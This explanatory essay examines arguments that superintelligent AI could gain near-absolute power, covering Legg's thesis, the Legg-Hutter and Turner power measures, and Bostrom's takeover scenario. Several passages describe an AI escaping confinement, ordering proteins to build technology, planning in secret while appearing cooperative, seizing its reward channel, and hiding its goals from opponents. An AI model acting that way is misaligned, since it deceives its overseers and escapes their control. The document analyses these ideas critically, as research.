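# Superintelligent AI and near-absolute power: the danger and the promise

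## Where the claim of near-absolute power comes from

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The word nearly always refers to a future machine. A system that outdid the best chemists, programmers, negotiators and generals at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every human player doesn't, because it can do nothing else. Some of the people who think about such machines expect them to have near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any physically possible outcome, no matter who resists. They tend to conclude both that this could go terribly and that it could go better than anything in history.

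In June 2008, Shane Legg stated the claim in a few sentences on the last page of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008). He went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can.) Most of the thesis covers the mathematics of idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and only the last chapter discusses whether anyone could build a highly intelligent machine and whether they should.

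His closing paragraph starts from a line by the English historian Lord Acton: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Acton wrote it to a fellow historian, Mandell Creighton, on 5 April 1887, in the first letter of the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton wanted them to presume the opposite, and more strongly the more power a person had held, because the law could not hold such people to account while they lived and historians had to do so afterward.

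Legg finds "a ring of truth" in this but thinks it may be too pessimistic about human nature. He argues that "power amplifies intention" and is neither good nor evil in itself. He thinks a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, if anything ever does, because by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He adds that careful preparation might avert disaster and also bring an age of prosperity unlike any before.

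Acton and Legg disagree about what power does to intentions. Acton thought power changes the person who has it, so good intentions at the start are poor evidence of later intentions. Legg treats the intention as fixed and power as increasing its effect. If Acton is right about people, Legg's formula is too reassuring for any case where people control the machine. It is much less clear whether anything similar holds for a machine, since Acton was generalising from popes and kings.

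The phrase has since circulated without its source. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016, quotes Legg as saying "in interviews" that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power". He may have repeated the phrase in an interview, but it appears in his thesis as part of a more guarded claim, that if there is ever to be "something approaching absolute power", a superintelligent machine would come close.

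### The argument in steps

Spread out, the paragraph and the pages before it contain an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. A machine could have far more of this ability than any human.
3. Ability on that scale would give its holder power, and close to absolute power.
4. Power serves whatever aim directs it, good or bad.
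5. So the outcome depends on the aim behind the machine, and on how well people prepare before it exists.

Legg doesn't number these, and he puts very unequal amounts of work into them.

The first is a choice of definition, which Legg defends at length. Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, a book chapter that begins with the thesis, gives his wording as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". He also turns it into a formula that scores any agent. The definition is about success, so someone who understood everything but never got anything done would not count as very intelligent. This means that Legg's notion of intelligence already includes a kind of power, and his "by definition" on the last page is fair for that kind, though not necessarily for others.

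Legg supports the second premise mostly by comparing brains with computer hardware. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of 2008 filled a room twice the size of a basketball court and drew 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. The brain's axons are about a micrometre wide, carry signals at up to 75 metres per second and fire at most a few hundred times a second. Legg gives the wires on a microchip as 45 nanometres wide (about 20 times thinner), with signals moving at 300 million metres per second (4 million times faster) and switching four billion times a second (20 million times the frequency). Machines could also use a different specialised algorithm for each type of problem, and could copy knowledge from one to another where humans need years of schooling. Legg adds that machines already carry more, fly higher and see further than any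 animal, and asks why intelligence would be the exception.

This seems persuasive as a case that machines could surpass the human brain, but weaker as a case that they could surpass it by a wide margin, because faster wires are not the same as greater success at achieving goals, and the thesis has no measurement that connects the two. Legg takes a rough figure of 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for the human cortex (10<sup>14</sup> synapses, each active about 100 times a second), against 10<sup>15</sup> for the fastest computer of the day, and remarks that if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the hardware will take ten years longer. He also concedes that designing such a machine might be beyond us, and says he aims only to show that nobody can rule it out.

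The argument depends most on its third premise, which gets the least support. Legg offers little more than the observation that humans dominate life on earth through intelligence, not size, strength or speed. He concludes that something significantly more intelligent than us would be a source of enormous power.

"Power" can mean the ability to bring about outcomes (power *to*) or the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not (power *over*). A laboratory that can make a vaccine has the first kind, while a government that can keep people at home until they have taken it has the second. An agent that is intelligent by Legg's definition has power *to*. Near-absolute power also requires power *over*, because it includes getting one's way against resistance. Legg's definition covers that only if its "wide range of environments" includes ones full of capable opponents who are trying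 to stop the agent.

The comparison with animals is meant to show that greater intelligence brings near-absolute power. The *Superintelligence FAQ* uses the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos and hunt them for sport. This is a very clear case of power over others. The FAQ also raises the natural objection that human civilisation did this, whereas a single human among lions with nothing to build from would be torn apart. It replies that a superintelligence would not start from nothing, since it would have human civilisation and technology around it to manipulate. That may be true, but the reply depends on facts about networks, factories and how easily people can be persuaded, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

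The fourth premise also requires some definitions. A final goal is one that an agent wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is one it wants because it helps to reach another. For someone saving money to live by the sea, the money is an instrumental goal and living by the sea is a final one. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers, or humanity, want it to pursue. Suppose a hospital sets an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system makes booking so tedious that patients give up, which shortens the list without getting anyone to a doctor sooner. That system is misaligned, and if Legg is right that power amplifies intention, making it more capable would make things worse.

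A machine would not need to be conscious to do any of this. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that chess programs pursue a goal very effectively though no one supposes they are conscious, and conclude that a machine could reshape the world according to its preferences in the same way. Those preferences might not match ours. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarises Nick Bostrom's worry in *Superintelligence* (2014) that, because the machine's intelligence would have a different origin from human intelligence, there is no special reason to think it would share any of our goals.

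Legg leaves unclear whose intention is meant in "power amplifies intention". When he writes that machine intelligence could bring wealth "if used constructively and safely", the machine is a tool and the intention belongs to its users. A page later, the machine itself achieves a vast range of goals, which makes it sound like an agent with its own aims. The phrase covers both cases, but they are different dangers with different remedies. Even a perfectly aligned machine would be dangerous in the hands of a tyrant.

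Legg argues that people should prepare early because technology advances in leaps while ethical thinking progresses slowly. People debated even racial and gender equality for centuries, and many places still don't accept them. If everyone waits until intelligent machines look imminent, there will be no time left to think the matter through. The case for preparing requires only a small probability that such machines will arrive, which is all Legg claims.

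### Earlier versions

Hardly any of this was new in 2008. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave a talk in 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip our feeble powers, since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing made this a prediction, and he understood computers, but he did not argue that being smarter than us would put machines in control. He also said little about benefits, apart from a joke or two about intellectuals having to keep up.

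In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in a passage that Legg quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make.

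Legg's quotation ends there with a full stop, but Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good's article also opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so the double expectation of rescue and danger was already present in his work. Good also took the power for granted. His reasoning is about who designs the better machine, and it would take a further argument to show who runs the world.

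How explosive the process is depends on how hard the improvements are to find, and a small calculation makes this clear. The *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines an AI that makes a breakthrough in AI research about every nine days, each of which makes it think 10% faster. The gaps between breakthroughs then form a geometric series:

$$9 + \frac{9}{1.1} + \frac{9}{1.1^2} + \dots = \frac{9}{1 - 1/1.1} = 99 \text{ days}$$

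On these assumptions, an unlimited number of breakthroughs would fit into a little over three months, though the machine would hit some physical limit first. (The FAQ's own dates are somewhat earlier.) If each breakthrough also takes 10% more work than the one before, the two effects cancel and breakthroughs keep arriving every nine days, which is still fast growth but nothing like a blow-up. If each takes 20% more work, the gaps keep getting longer. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop exists, but not which of these three cases we would be in. That depends on facts about AI research.

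In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this point the singularity because past it our ordinary ways of forecasting break down. He thought human extinction was a real possibility, but he also wrote about very good outcomes, including lives without any fixed end. Unlike Turing and Good, he argued for at least part of the claim about power. He compared a confined superintelligence to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also lead to escape. This gives a reason to think a superintelligence could overcome one kind of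 human resistance, which a definition of intelligence can't do alone, but it leaves open what the escaped mind could do against armies and governments.

In the same chapter, Legg describes the last of these writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as the main researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that worked on the safety of advanced AI. Legg notes that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* also came out in 2008. Its title includes both the danger and the promise, and of the four works it argues most fully that intelligence yields power.

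Yudkowsky thinks people underrate intelligence because the word makes them picture a professor rather than the gap between humans, who built guns and moon rockets, and every other living thing. He then describes how an AI that can only send messages might gain power. It works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make them to order, and persuades or pays someone to mix the results, which assemble themselves into the first crude tools of a new technology. Every step is speculative, the last much more so than the first. Still, critics can dispute each step, which they can't do when an argument simply infers such power from intelligence or makes it part of the definition.

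He is also careful about premise four, insisting that a machine's ability to do something is no evidence that it would want to. This weakens hopeful predictions as much as frightening ones. His remedy was "Friendly AI", roughly what people now call alignment. A superintelligence built this way could help against humanity's other dangers, but otherwise it might use us up as raw material while feeling nothing about us either way.

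### What Legg has said since

Legg kept this worry when he moved into industry. The *Superintelligence FAQ* also quotes him calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century", a phrase from his 2011 interview with the blogging site LessWrong. He told TIME in 2023 that he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how people reacted, since many found the subject "completely bonkers".

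The probabilities are now much higher than in Legg's thesis, where he asked readers to grant only a small chance. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* sets out the three-level scale he described in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole human range, up to new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence is the level beyond that. The hope he expressed in 2008 also remains in the episode description for *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, which promises "extraordinary possibilities for human flourishing".

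In September 2026 Legg launched the DeepMind Institute, which studies the deployment of AGI and its effects on society. He warned in a Financial Times interview at the time that capabilities must not outrun safety controls, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, had just called for companies to slow, but not stop, the release of the most advanced models, and Legg said this was "worth considering". He stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He also rejected claims from OpenAI and Nvidia executives that AGI had already arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) that Legg thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own standard, the ability to do most economically valuable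 cognitive work.

The DeepMind Institute's first essays divide between danger and promise, much as Legg's last paragraph did. On the institute's home page, Legg and his co-leaders, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, call for urgent interdisciplinary work on what AGI means for humanity. Their colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan write about keeping an AI's reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the Cambridge philosopher Cave (2026), an outside contributor, turns to the promise, arguing that averting apocalypse isn't enough and that people have to decide which transformations they want. This is close to Legg's old conclusion about preparation.

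These later accounts add no argument for premise three, the step from ability to near-absolute power, beyond what Legg wrote in 2008. In them he discusses timing, safety and purpose. He has since revised his dates again. Inc. Russia reported that he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics in November 2026, not all of which have been independently checked. That estimate does not cover superintelligence, which on his scale would come some years after AGI, if at all.

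## From achieving many goals to having power

When Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine could "by definition" achieve a vast range of goals, he was using a definition he had worked out with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a score for how well any agent, from a coin-flipper to a superintelligence, achieves goals in many environments. Whether Legg's phrase can support a claim about near-absolute power depends on what that score measures.

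### A score for agents

In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess "one" every time, but a good player will eventually notice if the coins are biased and change the guess. The reward sets the goal. In a chess environment the reward is for winning, and in a maze it is for getting out, so an agent that collects reward in many environments can achieve many goals.

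The universal intelligence measure adds up the agent's results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and Υ(π) is the agent's score.

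K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The shortest program for a random string of the same length is almost certainly about as long as the string. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, which is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents to get credit for the simple guess, as people do in IQ tests.

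Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities 2, 4 and 6. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. A narrow agent gets a reward of 1 in A and 0.1 in each of the others, while a broad agent gets 0.8 everywhere:

$$\text{narrow: } \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{64}(0.1) \approx 0.258$$

$$\text{broad: } \tfrac{1}{4}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{64}(0.8) \approx 0.263$$

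The broad agent scores only slightly higher, because most of the weight is on the one environment where the narrow agent is perfect. If the narrow agent had managed 0.2 in B and C, it would have scored 0.266 and won. So specialists are penalized only if their speciality is complicated. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. It gets a very low score because the rules of chess take many bits to write down and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

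Legg and Hutter already used the phrase "by definition" in 2007, to answer the objection that a huge table of memorised answers might score highly without any real intelligence. They replied that an agent with a very high Υ can, by definition, operate successfully in a wide range of environments, however it does so. Their reply is fair, but weaker than it looks.

E includes environments full of capable opponents, as long as a computer could in principle simulate them. But a program for a world with armies, markets and suspicious engineers would be very long, so that world would get almost no weight. An agent that failed completely in an environment of complexity 100 would lose less than 10<sup>−30</sup> from its score, so it could come extremely close to the maximum and still be helpless against opponents. In practice, an agent that did so well everywhere else would presumably do it by learning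 quickly, which should help against opponents too, but this doesn't follow from the definition.

The score also rewards sensible choices even when they turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player says yes every time, but on the thirteenth yes the questioner shoots the player. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter count yes as the more intelligent answer, and it is the better answer on average over many environments. But an agent's power depends on what it can do in the one world we live in.

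The measure also has a problem at the very top of the scale, because it needs the environment to control the reward. Legg and Hutter admit that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the framework would become meaningless, since a perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever. They suggest drug-taking as the human equivalent. A machine with near-absolute power could presumably take over whatever device delivers its reward, so the definition stops working for the kind of agent that Legg's claim is about. Legg and Hutter propose a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but this only helps if the agent can't tamper with that system.

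### Which environments count as simple

The three-environment example has a further weakness. Swap the complexities of A and C, so that A now has complexity 6 and C has complexity 2. Nothing about either agent has changed, but the narrow agent's score falls from 0.258 to about 0.047:

$$\tfrac{1}{64}(1) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.1) \approx 0.047$$

The broad agent still gets 0.263, because it does equally well everywhere. What was nearly a tie has become a rout.

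A swap like this is possible because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity is always measured relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. If one machine has a built-in command for chess, chess is simple on that machine and complicated on others. Mathematicians usually don't worry much about this, because a program written for one machine will run on another with a fixed-length translator in front. A 1,000-bit translator makes little difference to the compressed size of a large file. In the formula for Υ, however, the complexity is an exponent, so 1,000 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>. The swap above needed only four bits, a factor of 16.

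Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless people restrict the choice of machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) went much further in its criticism, which was partly of Hutter's own earlier work.

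Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had invented. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it gets the highest possible Υ, at least if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter make it fail by constructing an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and maximum reward forever after any other. They then choose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment 99% of the weight and divides the remaining 1% as before. AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. For a suitable machine, even the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

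The same problem can arise if the measure stays fixed and AIXI gets the bad machine. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI is nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary rule of behaviour leads to zero reward forever. It obeys the rule as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so, and because it never tries anything else, it never learns that this belief is false. Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum on the original measure.

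Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If one did, it would score higher under any weights. But for every agent there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rival, just as the constructed environment punishes AIXI's first move. So we can't call one agent more intelligent than another without first deciding which environments matter.

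Leike and Hutter call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", but much of the theory still holds. Prediction and compression work on any reference machine, because changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors or bits. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, even if it never learns what would have happened had it behaved differently. Leike and Hutter also say that people should consider the machines in their proofs unnatural. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural, but this may not matter much in practice. Few people would object to an agent's score because the testers left out a world where the first move permanently decides everything.

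So whether Legg's "by definition" holds depends on the choice of environments. If the list is restricted, reasonably, to situations like those on earth, an agent with a very high score would do well in most of them. That still describes only the agent's ability, and leaves out what situation the agent will actually be in.

### A score for positions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wrote down a formal measure of power itself. They start from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is roughly power *to*. Their environments consist of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. To find the power of a state, they ask how much reward a perfect player could collect from there, averaged over many possible goals:

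$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

In this formula, s is the state and R is a goal, expressed as a reward for every state. Goals are drawn from the distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over them. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. V*<sub>R</sub> is the largest total discounted reward that any way of acting could collect from s. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average, which keeps power on the same scale as a single reward.

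Take a state from which the agent must move to one of n end states and stay there forever. The reward of each end state is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A perfect player picks the end state with the highest reward, so the power of the starting state is the average highest value among n random numbers. All n of them fall below x with probability x<sup>n</sup>, which gives

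$$\text{POWER} = \int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\, dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Power is 1/2 with one end state, 3/4 with three, and 9/10 with nine, so each additional end state increases power, but by less than the one before.

The formula for POWER assumes perfect play, so it doesn't depend on how clever any actual agent is. POWER describes a position, averaged over goals, unlike Υ, which describes an agent, averaged over environments. In a position with only one end state, a brilliant agent gets 1/2 on average, the same as an agent that chooses by flipping a coin.

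A small extension of the example shows how ability and position combine. Suppose that an agent can examine only some of the end states and takes the best one it has examined. An agent that examines just one is choosing blindly. The entries are its average reward:

| | 1 end state open | 3 open | 9 open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent examines 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent examines up to 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
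| Agent examines up to 9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Extra ability doesn't help an agent that has only one option, and an agent that can't tell its options apart doesn't benefit from having more of them. This model is very simple, and it rules out the most interesting possibility, that a clever agent might improve its own position.

The same paper also shows that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So a prison cell with an unlocked door gives such an agent almost as much power as the street outside. A more intelligent agent can find exits that others would miss, but a cell with no way out gives it very little power however intelligent it is. Vinge thought a confined superintelligence could surely get out, and people who disagree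 about this mostly disagree about how many exits the world has.

Turner and colleagues prove that an agent's power is greatest when it can move from its present state to any other in one step, and can stay wherever it likes. Nobody is in that position, but some agents are much closer to it than others, and being very close corresponds to near-absolute power.

This measure depends on which goals count, a weakness much like that of Υ. If the only goal counted were being switched off, an agent would have the most power possible when it was switched off. Turner and colleagues respond with theorems about what holds for most goals, and use them to argue that agents would tend to seek power.

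### Bits of optimisation

A third proposal measures what an agent actually brings about. In September 2008, a few months after Legg finished his thesis, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, suggested that one could measure the power of a mind by how small a target it hits. List all the possible outcomes, and count those that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got. Then

$$\text{optimisation power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

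An agent that gets its favourite out of eight outcomes has exerted 3 bits of optimisation power. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms would make any car, so whoever arranged them that way exerted a great deal of optimisation power.

Legg objected in the comments that the size of a target isn't enough to tell how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. For example, a machine might have 100 dials with 1,000 settings each, and a meter that rises whenever a dial gets closer to its correct setting. There are 10<sup>300</sup> combinations, so setting the machine correctly takes about 997 bits of optimisation power. But a trivial program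 can do it in at most 100,000 steps by turning each dial until the meter stops rising. Opening a safe with a six-digit code takes only 20 bits, but a burglar with no clues needs half a million attempts on average.

Yudkowsky replied that Legg was confusing how hard a problem feels with how much optimisation goes into solving it. Deep Blue's programmers could win another game by pressing a button, but the program still had to steer each game to a win. He added that how trivial something looks depends on the observer's intelligence. Legg was unconvinced, because Yudkowsky had offered the number as a measure of a mind's power, yet a very simple algorithm on modest hardware had an enormous score.

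Legg seems to be right about minds. Yudkowsky's stronger point, about danger, is that if an AI steers the world into a state without people, it makes no difference whether anyone considers the AI intelligent. But the dial-turning program exerts 997 bits and threatens nobody, so the number of bits indicates danger only if the outcomes are states of the world that people care about.

Yudkowsky never meant the raw number to measure intelligence. In *Optimization* he suggested dividing it by the resources used, and his follow-up post in October, *Measuring Optimization Power*, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A commenter on that post pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is using the intelligence of the engineers who designed it. Both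 remarks seem correct, and together they show why nobody can judge an agent's ability from its results without knowing what resources it had. Forum users were still arguing about the measure in 2012. In *How to measure optimisation power*, one of them found it of little practical use and preferred AIQ, a test of Legg's that approximates Υ.

### What near-absolute power also requires

An agent with a very high Υ would still need at least three things that are not part of the definition to have near-absolute power.

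A superintelligent AI needs access to the parts of the world it wants to change. Legg and Hutter's framework assumes this access, because every environment in it includes a channel for the agent's actions. Real machines have only the channels that people give them or that they manage to open. A commenter on *Optimization* thought it odd to define intelligence as the ability to shape the world, since a man who lost his limbs would immediately become much less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man would lose optimisation power but keep his intelligence. He added that anyone who could still shape the world as he wished without limbs must be very intelligent. This is true, but it doesn't show that every very intelligent person could do it.

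The agent also needs resources. Another commenter imagined two identical computers underground on the moon, running the same software. Only one has enough energy nearby to build up its capabilities and get off the moon, so their futures are completely different despite their equal abilities. Yudkowsky himself wrote that how much one can accomplish depends on the resources one starts with, and that it takes an economy and a history of science to produce a nuclear power plant. The definition of Υ leaves out even the resources needed for thinking. Legg and Hutter deliberately put no limit on computation, so an agent could have an excellent score and need more hardware than anyone could build.

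Finally, opposition has to be weak. In the earlier position with nine end states, the rewards from largest to smallest are on average 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0.1. If an opponent closes six end states at random, the best of the remaining three is worth 0.75 on average. If the opponent knows what the agent wants, it will close the agent's six favourites and leave it with the seventh best, worth 0.3 on average. That is less than the 0.5 the agent would expect from a single end state that nobody had interfered with. An agent that expects resistance therefore has a reason to hide its goals.

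In another comment on Yudkowsky's posts, Legg argued that a superintelligent machine would have reason to consider whether God exists. He wrote that very little can stop such a machine when it is on a mission, and that about the only thing that could is another superintelligent entity, such as one that created the universe. He gave no argument that very little could stop it, and his exception shows that the claim can't be true by definition. Suppose an agent with a very high Υ is copied, and the two copies work in the same world on opposite goals, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Each has the same Υ as before, but they can't both get their way. Any number of machines can be superintelligent at once, but at most one of two opposed machines can have near-absolute power. Whether a superintelligent machine has that power therefore depends a great deal on how far ahead of its opponent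 it is.

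## How a lead in AI could become control over the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how a machine could get far enough ahead of all its opponents to take control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes how a small lead over rival projects could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination.

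The advantage needed to control the world depends on the opposition. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. A state that can destroy every city on earth doesn't rule the world if another state can do the same in return.

### Bostrom's steps

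Bostrom imagines several projects trying to build advanced AI, with one slightly ahead. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his evidence from earlier technologies, where the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead rarely matters much, but Bostrom thinks AI could be an exception because the leader can use its AI to speed up its own research.

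He describes the growth of a machine's intelligence with a fraction, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, also sets out:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power here means the skilled effort put into improving the system, not a number of bits, as it does for Yudkowsky. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply all the effort. Later the project may reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, when much of the effort comes from the AI itself and Good's intelligence explosion would begin. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom expects effort to rise and recalcitrance to fall during the takeoff, when a machine goes from human level to superintelligence.

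He expects low recalcitrance partly because a new human-level AI could read the internet at great speed and its owners could buy it much more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why the AI wouldn't have read the internet already, on the way to human level, and why its developers would have left cheap hardware unused. The objection has held up, since language models had read a large part of the internet long before anyone compared them with skilled professionals. A human-level AI could therefore no longer make a sudden gain that way. The argument for a fast takeoff now depends mostly on the AI's own contribution to research.

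An AI that gets through the takeoff could acquire what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers. Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014) lists six:

- intelligence amplification, which is the ability to improve its own intelligence
- strategizing, which covers planning for distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and getting people to do what it wants
- hacking, for gaining control of computers and money
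- technology research, including military technology
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else

The AI doesn't need all of these abilities at the start, because one that is very good at AI research but poor with people could give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it gradually takes over that work and acquires the superpowers it lacks. It then makes long-term plans in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly once people can no longer stop it. People who controlled such an AI could use the same abilities for their own ends.

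Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if it is substantially better at the relevant task than the rest of civilisation combined, including everyone else's machines. A system that plans better than any general doesn't have the strategy superpower if the world's general staffs, with their own AI advisers, can plan as well as it does. An agent with all six superpowers would almost by definition be able to get its way, so the hard part of the argument is showing that anyone could acquire them.

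All six abilities are also mental. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university map of the book's central argument, states the premise that the AI has both the cognitive and the physical means to control any resources on earth. The AI would have to gain the physical means by using its mental abilities on existing people, companies and machinery.

The abilities also have to belong to a single actor. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI could together be more capable than humanity without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies. Control of new technologies usually spreads in this way, since their owners make more money by selling them. Her example is a lone inventor of writing, who probably should not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power, however much writing might have sped up further inventions.

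### What a head start is worth

If two projects follow the same path and one is some months ahead, the value of those months depends on how fast both are improving. With a constant doubling time, the leader's advantage is

$$\frac{\text{leader's ability}}{\text{follower's ability}} = 2^{\,\text{lead}\,/\,\text{doubling time}}$$

A four-month lead makes an AI twice as capable as its rival if ability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if ability doubles every month.

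| | Doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-month lead | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4-month lead | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 12-month lead | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A faster takeoff can turn an ordinary lead into an enormous lead in capability, even if the follower falls no further behind in time.

Bostrom's fraction gives a constant doubling time if the AI supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI improves by the same amount each month, and the leader's relative advantage shrinks. For example, if both AIs gain one unit a month and the leader is four months ahead, the leader is twice as intelligent as the follower when they are at 8 and 4, but only 1.1 times as intelligent when they are at 44 and 40.

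The advantage can also grow. Suppose recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling the AI's intelligence *I* makes improvement twice as easy. Then

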